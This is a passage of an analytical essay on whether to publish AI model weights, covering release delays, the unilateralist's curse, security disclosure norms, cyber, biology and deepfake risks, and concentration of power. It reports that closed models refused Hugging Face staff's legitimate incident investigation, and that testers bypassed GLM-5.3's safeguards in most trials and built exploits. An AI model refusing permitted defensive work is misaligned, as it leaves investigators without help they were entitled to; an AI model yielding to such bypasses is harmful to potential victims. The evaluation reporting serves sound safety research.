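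When an open model catches up with a closed one, its users may be better off than users of the closed model. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open models. It also estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it had matched. An attacker who waited a few months could have the same ability at a lower price, without a company monitoring how they used it.

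### What a delay is worth

Suppose people misuse a new capability three times a month until defenders finish building a defence, which takes ten months.

| Decision | Misuse begins | Defence ready | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | Now | Month 10 | 30 |
| Withhold for four months; defenders start now | Month 4 | Month 10 | 18 |
| Withhold for four months; defenders start on publication | Month 4 | Month 14 | 30 |

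If defenders use the four months, exposure lasts six months instead of ten, and there are 18 incidents instead of 30. If they don't, all 30 still happen, but later.

The table leaves out honest users. AISI lists some benefits of open weights for them: they can run a model without sending data to its developer, adapt it, and rely on it not to change. Hugging Face's staff also used the open model GLM-5.2 after the July break-in, which they could not have done if Z.ai had kept it private. Suppose that each month without the weights harms honest users as much as two incidents would harm their victims. A four-month delay then does as much harm as eight incidents. It prevents 12 incidents if defenders use the time and none if they don't, so a developer should wait only if the chance that defenders will use the time is above two-thirds.

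If access through an API met three-quarters of honest users' needs, the delay would lead to two additional incidents instead of eight. Waiting would then be worthwhile if there were more than a one-in-six chance that defenders would use the time.

Now suppose that someone else publishes an equivalent model after only one month. Withholding then prevents at most three incidents instead of 12, but the loss to honest users also falls from eight to two, because they can download the other model. The ratio of benefit to loss stays the same, so early publication by someone else makes the decision less important but does not make withholding a mistake. To show that it is a mistake, critics have to argue that defenders will waste the time or that honest users lose more than the delay saves.

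Defenders can use the delay only if they know what to prepare for and have the tools to do it. Grover's lead author complained that OpenAI had denied researchers the model they needed to build detectors. AISI sees the lag as preparation time for defenders who already have access to the best closed models. Even then, some will be too slow. A critic of open releases says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that ransomware criminals can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. A four-month delay is only limited help to a hospital that needs a year to replace old equipment.

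Z.ai tried a much shorter delay with GLM-5.3. According to the model's documentation, the company had trained it to find security flaws, and its hacking ability developed faster than expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai postponed the release of the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai gave selected security partners access in the meantime.

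Z.ai then released the weights under a licence with no restrictions on use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the example, a two-week delay would prevent one or two incidents at most. Z.ai's partners may have found and fixed some serious flaws in that time, but most organisations can't install an update across all their computers that quickly. The release also left other developers with less reason to withhold models that are no better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

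### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose 20 groups can each publish a dangerous model. All of them mean well, and publishing would do more harm than good. Each group judges for itself and has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone because any member can act alone. They compare it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many people could have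 introduced rabbits, and only one of them had to misjudge the result for it to happen.

One group can make a difference by withholding its code, even if another will probably publish. If one of the 20 certainly withholds, the chance that another publishes is still about 62%. That leaves a 38% chance that the model stays private, compared with none if the group publishes, and this could matter a great deal if the model is dangerous enough. Absolutists can read the 64% as evidence that a cautious group deprives honest users of a model without keeping it from criminals, but that reading underestimates the group's effect.

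Opponents of absolutism see the same figure as a reason to coordinate. On average, 19 of the 20 groups judge correctly, but when they act separately the result is still usually wrong. If they all followed a majority vote and their errors were independent, the chance of a wrong decision to publish would be less than one in a billion. Real groups share many assumptions, so a vote would be less reliable, but it would still prevent one unusually optimistic group from deciding for the rest.

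Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. Groups can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They can allow for the curse in their own judgement, since a group that is alone in wanting to publish has probably overestimated the benefits. Or they can defer to the collective decision even if they disagree with it. Leahy did something like the first and third when he invited objections before releasing his model and then held back out of respect for other people's caution. The Brown students asked GPT-2's developers for technical advice and got no reply, but they did not consult OpenAI's policy team about their plan to release the model.

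The events of 2019 also show that developers' decisions about publishing are not independent. OpenAI's example persuaded several companies to wait. But when the Grover team released its largest model in September, it argued that the release would do little harm because similar models were already public. One release can therefore lead to others, including by groups that would otherwise have waited.

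The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse when everyone has a veto. If a company lets any of 20 reviewers block a release, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless model, it will block about 64% of its harmless models. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this problem, which should worry anyone who wants every release to pass many separate checks.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often benefited the world. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle may not look good when applied to history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They suggest that people may remember such successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past may have been too obedient, so that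 some rashness was a useful correction.

The objection is a good reason not to demand agreement before every release. It is weaker for model weights that could help someone kill many people, because critics can later answer a mistaken book or leaked document but can't withdraw weights once they are released.

Coordination is easier among companies than among researchers in general. Shevlane notes that managers at a company can block a paper's publication, while universities have little power to do so. At one large AI conference in 2020, researchers from nearly 500 organisations presented over 1,000 papers. Far fewer groups can afford to train a leading model, but they work under different governments, some of which may favour open release.

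As computing gets cheaper, more groups can build any particular model. If each group independently has a 5% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five groups and 99% with 100. An agreement among the first few developers could delay publication, but it would have to keep adding members as more groups became able to build the model.

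## Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers

A delay prevents harm only if defenders use it, and some people think defenders would do better with no delay. They argue that publishing dangerous code helps defenders more than attackers, so withholding it makes everyone less safe. Supporters of open AI often borrow this argument from computer security, where researchers have disputed it for decades.

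### Full and coordinated disclosure

Under full disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program publishes all the details at once, often with exploit code that attacks it. In the early 1990s many researchers complained that nothing happened when they reported flaws privately to the vendor (the company that makes the program). In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people could post the details.

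Supporters of full disclosure assume that some criminals already know about a software flaw before it is published. If so, secrecy mainly stops the owners of vulnerable computers from protecting themselves, for example by switching off the faulty feature. Publication also pressures vendors. Schneier argued in a 2007 essay that vendors used to treat secret flaws as a public relations problem, and that they fix flaws routinely only because researchers publish them. Opponents reply that publication also alerts criminals who didn't know about the flaw, and that many owners install fixes late or never.

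Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise. The researcher tells the vendor about a flaw privately and sets a date to publish it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it by then. CERT, an American centre that coordinates such reports, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days and usually waits 30 days after a fix before publishing the technical details. According to Google, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws its team reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier.

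As an invented example, suppose a gang that knows about a flaw breaks into five companies a week, and that attackers break into 40 a week once the details are public. Under full disclosure, the vendor takes four weeks to write a fix and its customers take two more to install it. Under coordinated disclosure, the vendor takes 12 weeks and the details come out with the fix. A vendor under no pressure takes a year.

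| Break-ins | A gang already knows the flaw | Nobody else knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 260 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 240 | 240 |
| Coordinated disclosure | 140 | 80 |

Coordinated disclosure is better than full disclosure whether or not anyone else finds the flaw, because attackers have the details for only two weeks before customers are safe. But silence is best if nobody else ever finds it, so a researcher has to guess how likely that is.

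### Attacks and fixes after publication

The evidence supports the claim that publication makes vendors work faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang used records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus to estimate that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. They also found that open-source developers released fixes faster than vendors of closed software.

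Publication also attracts attackers. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) examined data from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software. It identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to such attacks. These attacks went on for 312 days on average before the flaws were disclosed. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times.

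Both sides can use these results. Attackers had known about those 18 flaws for months, as supporters of full disclosure would expect, but far more attacks followed once the flaws were public. The study also selected flaws that attackers had exploited in secret, which doesn't happen to most flaws. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder et al., 2020) found that only about 4% of catalogued flaws had public exploit code within a year. Publishing an exploit for one of the others may give attackers code they would never have written.

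Even a fix can reveal a flaw, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks on honeypots, which are decoy computers that record what intruders do. When a vendor fixed a previously secret flaw, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. Coordinated disclosure therefore works best when customers install fixes faster than attackers can study them.

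### GitHub and the Microsoft Exchange exploit

On 2 March 2021, Microsoft released emergency fixes for its Exchange email servers because attackers were already breaking into them. About a week later, Nguyen Jang, a Vietnamese researcher, posted exploit code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The code needed some changes before it would work, but GitHub removed it within hours. GitHub acknowledged that such code has educational value, but said attackers were actively exploiting the flaw.

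Many security researchers objected. Dave Kennedy, who founded a security company, was appalled that Microsoft would remove code aimed at its own product after it had published a fix. GitHub hosted plenty of exploits for other companies' products, so it was reasonable to suspect a double standard. But Marcus Hutchins, a researcher known for stopping the WannaCry worm, considered it reckless to publish a complete exploit while tens of thousands of Exchange servers still lacked the fix. The removal probably gained little time, since a few days later another researcher published code that needed only minor changes to work.

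GitHub proposed new rules in April, asked for comments, and adopted a revised version in June. The rules distinguish research from support for active attacks, and GitHub later used this distinction as a model for its deepfake rule. GitHub assumes that people who post exploits mean well, but forbids them, for example, to host files that malware downloads onto victims' computers. If people abuse a dual-use project very widely, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by requiring visitors to log in, and may remove it as a last resort. The project's owner can appeal.

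This policy makes GitHub wait for evidence of actual abuse. That suits software exploits fairly well, because most target one program and lose their value as customers install the fix. An AI model that finds new flaws does not become obsolete in that way.

### When publication favours defence

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn that people in AI have borrowed conclusions about publication from computer security. They accept that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but argue against assuming the same about AI research.

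Their framework has five factors. Publication helps attackers less if they would get the knowledge anyway, and more if they can understand and apply it. It helps defenders more if it leads people to put resources into finding a solution, if an effective solution exists, and if that solution can easily reach everyone who needs it.

These factors give different answers for software flaws, dangerous biology and sexual deepfakes:

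| Factor | One software flaw | Dangerous biology | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because others find the same flaws | Experts might; novices much less often | Usually, because capable tools are already public |
| Can they use it? | Easily, once someone publishes working code | Only with materials and laboratory skill | Yes, with photographs and a computer |
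| Does publication bring in defenders? | Yes, the vendor and other researchers | Yes, but few have the necessary laboratories | A few, mainly to build detectors |
| Is there an effective solution? | Usually a fix | Sometimes a vaccine or drug | Hardly, since exposing a fake does not undo the humiliation |
| Can it reach everyone? | In days with automatic updates, but in months or never on old equipment | In months or years | Only if every site removes every copy |

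The software column describes a flaw in a single program. A model that finds flaws in thousands of programs creates work for thousands of maintainers at once, and some of those programs have one unpaid maintainer or none. Someone can therefore support full disclosure of a single flaw and oppose publishing such a model without contradiction.

The framework includes no method for weighing one factor against another. This is difficult in biology, for example, where attackers find published knowledge hard to use but defenders also find it hard to respond.

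### Measuring marginal risk

Kilcher defended GPT-4chan by arguing that it added no harm to what was already possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a method for estimating this marginal risk in six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) also lists. Phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into revealing their passwords, can serve as an example:

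1. Specify the threat. Criminals use an open model to write phishing emails to office workers.
2. Assess the existing risk without open models. Criminals already write such emails themselves or copy old ones.
3. Assess the existing defences. Spam filters, browser warnings and login codes stop many attacks, however well the criminal writes.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A good test would compare how many passwords criminals steal with the model and without it, since fluent emails alone prove little.
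5. Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against. The same filters may catch the new emails, or companies may need different ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The estimate might assume, for instance, that criminals will not use the model to hold convincing telephone conversations.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier studies of misuse, including hacking and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to estimate the marginal risk properly. They also found that researchers often disagreed because they had studied different steps. For example, one researcher may show that a model answers questions about a dangerous virus, and a critic may reply that the answers are in a library. Both can be right without having measured whether the model makes an attack more likely to succeed.

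The method prevents people from blaming open models for everything that criminals do with them. But a lack of evidence about marginal risk does not show that the risk is small, and some of the evidence in step 4 may appear only after a release that nobody can reverse. The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. A new open image model may add a great deal to what people could do with photo-editing software and almost nothing to what they could do with last year's open models. The second kind of comparison, which OpenAI used in its test of gpt-oss, lets the baseline rise as more capable open models are released.

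### Hugging Face's defence with an open model

The best evidence that open weights help defenders comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attacking agents left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the company needed to understand it quickly. Closed models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of this work. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff had to include real attack commands in their requests, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

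The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. They identified which passwords and keys the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. None of the attackers' data or the company's credentials had to leave its systems.

*When guardrails go wrong*, a column published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the case a clear example of why open models make cyber defence easier. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated.

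The incident supports a narrower claim than Delangue's. A closed provider could avoid refusals by approving investigators before an attack, as OpenAI tries to do with Daybreak. Privacy is harder to provide through an API. Hugging Face recommends that other companies test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

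GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the log, although CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put its hacking ability some months behind the closed models. Investigators do not always need the most capable model, so they may lose less than the case first suggests when a developer keeps a leading model private for a few months.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 and the replies

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, gave more capability to attackers as well as defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the model. Anthropic had given its own Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. The researchers think GLM-5.3 ended that head start.

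*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's V8 engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while its predecessor GLM-5.2 succeeded in none. With a smaller version of the model, researchers turned public information about known flaws into an exploit for $20.40, using eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention.

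Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards altogether. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious people can do, but acknowledged that it can help defenders too.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if customers distrust open ones. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn mentions this motive but thinks the company is right, and expects installing fixes to be harder than finding flaws. CAISI, which has no product to sell, also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking. Anthropic and CAISI both tested what the model can do, which is only part of what Kapoor and colleagues ask for in step 4.

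Z.ai had answered the general objection when it announced the model. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams rather than controlled by a few companies. It also said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but these don't protect people from users who turn them off.

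Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta, agrees with parts of both positions. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, he discusses why AI has so far favoured defenders, but also how states could train open models such as GLM further for attacks. In an essay on GLM-5.2, he argues for moving beyond a debate about denying attackers access to the leading models. That is sensible now that attackers have GLM-5.3, but it does not help a developer decide whether to publish a more capable model.

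Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, made the boldest reply. More than a month after Z.ai released the weights, he wrote that little had publicly changed, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more attacks but no sudden collapse. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this at the end of October but admitted he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word. Several serious flaws had become public in the meantime, and security teams were struggling to keep up.

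### Fixes that reveal flaws

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether attackers could use GLM-5.3 to exploit flaws in Firefox by studying the published fixes. Mozilla puts these fixes in public source code before they reach users. The model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out.

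GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, it built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer without the visitor doing anything further. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped the work.

The attacks were harder than they appear from those figures. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total on Firefox, partly to build a realistic test environment, and about as much on Chrome without success. An attacker must also get people to visit the page, as Lambert points out. The model needed a second flaw, which nobody had published, to attack recent versions of Firefox. The researchers reported that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. The researchers make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders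 overall.

Closed source code offers less protection than it used to. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish.

Delangue thinks AI helps defenders more when software is open source, because anyone can inspect and repair it, and helps attackers more when software is closed, because its security relied on people being unable to read the code. The Indian Express' *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* supports this view. The Windows result fits his claim about closed software, but Firefox is open source, and its public fixes gave the attackers their starting point. Open code is an advantage only if developers can get repairs to users quickly, so Ament and colleagues recommend releasing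 updates faster and keeping fixes private until users can install them.

### Two flaws in PHP

The October disclosure of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, shows how coordinated disclosure can work. Some of the underlying bugs had been known since 2024, but people thought them too complex to exploit. The Vanguard USA reports that the security firm Calif built exploits in August, partly with OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI and another firm, Wiz, later found the flaws independently. Keeping the flaws secret would have been a poor plan, since three groups could find them within months.

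Sundararajan's *Black October* recounts that some details leaked well before the fix was ready. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the official announcement. But coordination gave the internet company Cloudflare time to switch on protections for its customers about nine hours before the announcement. It then saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in 45 minutes, and later millions.

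According to *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security firm Hacktron, attackers had to adapt the exploit to each target, and confirmed break-ins were much rarer than attempts. One campaign took control of 24 firewalls, two of them at an organisation linked to the US government. Hacktron found that leading closed models could adapt the exploit to a new target within hours, while the open models it tested could not. That makes it harder to blame open weights for October's attacks, although Hacktron expects the gap between open and closed models to narrow.

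Publishing a single software flaw usually favours defenders if the vendor gets a warning first and customers can install the fix quickly. Publishing a model that finds flaws helps some defenders more than others. A company with engineers and automatic updates can use the model to repair its systems, while a hospital with old equipment faces the attacks without getting the repairs. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws for defenders without its weights being public, so releasing such weights mostly helps defenders whom developers have not approved or who cannot send their data elsewhere. So far, that benefit does not justify releasing a leading model before the main software vendors have had time to use it.

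### Biology

Publication can help defenders against a disease that is already spreading. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. The vaccine worked very well, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, too late to protect people from the first wave, and most of the world waited longer.

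Secrecy about the genome would have been pointless, because the virus was already infecting people. The question is harder when researchers create a danger that does not yet exist outside the laboratory. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first recommended leaving key details out of the papers. Supporters of publication argued that health officials could watch for the same mutations in wild viruses, and in 2012 the board accepted revised versions of both papers. The warning had some defensive value, but nobody could protect the world's population from the altered virus the way a software update protects computers.

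The main obstacle for an attacker is practical work, which a model can help with only indirectly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested how much models help. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of making a virus.

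Only 5.2% of the group with models completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them. The difference could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models could also have reduced the chance of success.

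This trial is much better evidence than a test of whether a model can answer biology questions, because it measures what people could do with the answers. It suggests that models available in mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. But so few people in either group finished the series that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists or the more capable models of 2026. And because it compared models with the internet, it did not isolate the effect of publishing weights.

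Still, Hong and colleagues' result weakens the case for withholding a general language model just because it knows some biology. The case is stronger for a specialised tool that designs dangerous viruses, since a trained attacker could use it and defences take months at best. For such a tool, leaving out some viral data, as the Evo 2 team did, makes more sense than relying on defenders to catch up. Researchers who need the capability for vaccine work can use it under supervision without it being released to everyone.

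### Sexual deepfakes

Publication helps defenders least against sexual deepfakes. Researchers can use an open image model to build a detector, which may help a newspaper decide whether a picture is genuine. But a schoolgirl's classmates may know that a picture of her is fake and share it anyway. She needs people to stop making and spreading the images, and having the model's weights does not help her stop them.

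*Deepfakes on Demand*, the 2025 study by Hawkins and colleagues, counted downloadable models of identifiable people. It used descriptions and download counts from Hugging Face and Civitai, another site for sharing image models. Civitai hosted most of the files. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many descriptions indicated that the files were for making sexual images, although both sites' terms forbade this.

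Photo-editing software had already made fake nudes possible, but someone had to work on each picture. Hawkins and colleagues report that a person can now adapt an open model to a new face in about 15 minutes on a good home computer, and anyone who downloads the result can make as many pictures as they like. The marginal risk compared with photo editing is large, and existing defences do little to reduce it. The study counts files and downloads, so it cannot show how many pictures people made or how many were sexual. The 4chan study by Cui and colleagues provides some of the missing evidence, since it found that people used open models to make large shares of the fakes.

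Publishing an undressing tool, or a file made to produce nudes of a particular woman, helps abusers, and no defensive benefit makes up for that. Publishing a new general image model helps them less, because they already have older ones. Withholding it would protect few people unless the model made fakes noticeably easier to produce or more convincing.

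## Whether concentrated control of AI is the greater danger

Someone can accept that a published model will help criminals and still want it published because they fear concentrated control more. A developer that withholds a powerful model still has it, and a government may be able to make the developer share it. Absolutists and accelerationists both tend to think this is worse than scattered misuse. Stallman objects to software authors having power over users, Verdon fears a cartel of large companies and the government, and Andreessen gives a similar warning in his essays.

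### The argument from concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, a computer scientist who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, gave a strong version of the argument in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He grants that AI may become extremely powerful, as people who favour restrictions believe. If so, anyone with full access to the best models will have a large advantage over everyone else. Licensing rules would take that access away from the public, but large companies and governments would keep it. On this argument, people should worry more about leaving AI with a few people as they expect it to become more powerful.

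The argument also relies on some harms being easier to correct than others. When a criminal misuses a model, the police, the courts and other users of AI can still respond. A government or company with exclusive control of AI could use it against the institutions that might correct the abuse, such as newspapers and judges, and the damage could last for generations.

Concentrated control of AI can be dangerous even if nobody in charge is malicious. Microsoft's letter on open weights observes that if everyone depends on a few closed models, a fault or a break-in at one company affects a great many people. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues more narrowly that government restrictions currently threaten innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security.

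Dario Amodei also treats concentrated power as the greater danger, but he doubts that publishing weights is a remedy for it. In the reply to the letter that Anthropic published, his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it to dominate other countries or repress its own people. He ranks this above misuse by criminals.

Even if concentration is by far the worse outcome, the argument doesn't settle whether to publish a particular model, because one model changes each risk only slightly and the choice depends on the size of those changes. Suppose a lasting dictatorship would be ten times as bad as an attack that killed a million people. If withholding a model raised the chance of the dictatorship by 0.01 percentage points and publishing it raised the chance of the attack by 0.2 points, publishing would do twice as much expected harm (0.2 × 1 against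 0.01 × 10). If withholding raised the chance of dictatorship by 0.05 points instead, publishing would be the better choice. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the effect of one release on the political order is even harder to measure than its effect on crime.

The two dangers are also connected. A government would find it much easier to introduce mass surveillance after an attack that killed thousands of people, so anyone who shares bayeslord's fear of surveillance has their own reason to keep the most dangerous models out of circulation.

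### What open weights leave concentrated

Publishing weights may also spread power less than the argument assumes. David Gray Widder, who led the study of the deepfake project, made this objection in *Open (For Business)* (2023), written with Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. They examined what a company needs to build and sell an AI system, including computing power, data, labour and programming tools as well as the model.

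Releasing weights gives away only the model. Nvidia still makes most of the chips, and a few cloud companies still own most of the large data centres. Developers of leading models also pay many people, often badly, to label data and rate answers, and a small group can't afford that. Even the free programming tools favour large companies. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, and each company benefits when outsiders write code that fits easily into its own systems.

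Widder, West and Whittaker accept that openness lets people examine, reuse and extend a model, but they doubt that this alone will make the industry less concentrated. Someone who downloads Llama can adapt it but can't build its successor, and may have to rent computers from one of the companies that already dominate the market. The researchers also warn that companies use the language of openness to argue against regulation.

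The market in 2026 supports them only in part. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models. In August, 60% of the American traffic, measured by the amount of text processed, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Developers who use such a service are unusually willing to switch models, so the share for all American businesses may be lower. But OpenRouter can't count models that companies run on their own machines.

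Price is a large part of the appeal. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model to customers, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Open weights have therefore taken business and pricing power from closed developers, an outcome that is less likely on Widder, West and Whittaker's account.

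But open weights spread the use of AI much more than the ability to build it, because users still depend on a small number of laboratories to train the next model. A copy of last year's weights will keep working, but it won't improve much unless someone publishes a successor. The Manhattan Institute notes that American companies release open models so irregularly that developers can't plan around them.

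Being able to use a model is enough to provide some checks on power, even if the model is not the best in the world. A newspaper that runs one on its own computers can search leaked documents without showing them to a technology company, and no provider can cut it off in the middle of an investigation.

### When open weights help the powerful

Governments and large companies can download published weights too, and they can run many more copies. Suppose a government has enough computers for 100,000 copies of a model and its opponents have enough for 100. If the government already has an equally good model of its own, publication helps only the opponents. If neither side has one, publication helps both, but the government can run a thousand times as many copies.

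Publishing model weights can weaken a rich state that trains its own models and strengthen a poorer dictatorship that can't. The dictatorship could use the weights to read its citizens' messages, and the developer could not cut off its access. Researchers linked to the Chinese army have already built a military tool on Llama, in violation of Meta's terms.

The Chinese government does not appear to regard the release of open weights as a serious loss of control, which is some evidence against the view that open weights naturally undermine concentrated power. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, but has so far let them continue. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) doubts that officials see open models as a threat to Communist Party rule. Dissidents still have to get past identity checks and surveillance to reach large numbers of people online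 in China, and the models come with some political censorship. The most capable models can also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Webster bases this judgement on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts, and officials could be mistaken about the threat.

Amodei adds that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Publishing other models might help people defend themselves against it, but would not make its owner give it up.

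### SB 1047 and the first federal policies

California lawmakers faced the concentration argument in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on critical infrastructure.

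Opponents predicted that the bill would end the release of large open models, because developers can't shut down weights that other people have downloaded. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to switch off. By then, Wiener had limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, which largely answered her objection.

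Meta did not want to be liable for what other people did with its models after altering them, and this objection was harder to meet. Under the final bill, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model would become responsible for the result, but the original developer would remain responsible for cheaper alterations. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so the bill would have made publishing a dangerous model legally risky. Wiener's supporters could regard that as its purpose, while people worried about concentration saw a rule that only companies with closed models could safely follow.

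OpenAI and Google opposed the bill even though it might have given them an advantage. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main stated reason was that the bill would give the public false confidence by regulating the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This objection had little to do with openness. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

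In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, finished the inquiry required by Biden's executive order. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, recommended against restricting open weights at that time. The NTIA counted reducing the market power of a few large developers as a benefit of open weights.

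The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting the open release of AI models or to rule out restrictions on future ones. It advised the government to collect evidence about risks, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and be ready to act. This policy is sensible as long as the warning signs appear before someone publishes dangerous weights.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration left the choice between open and closed release to developers. It also told agencies to encourage open models, partly by helping start-ups and researchers get computing power, which addresses one of the shortages Widder, West and Whittaker identified. But the administration was mainly concerned with competition between countries, and wanted American open models to become the standard for businesses and researchers worldwide. Someone could support this goal without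 minding if a few American companies controlled the technology.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

By the summer of 2026, the strongest open models were Chinese. In *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, Chow (2026) reported growing speculation that the administration would restrict open models, for security reasons and because Chinese ones were becoming so popular. On 24 July, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

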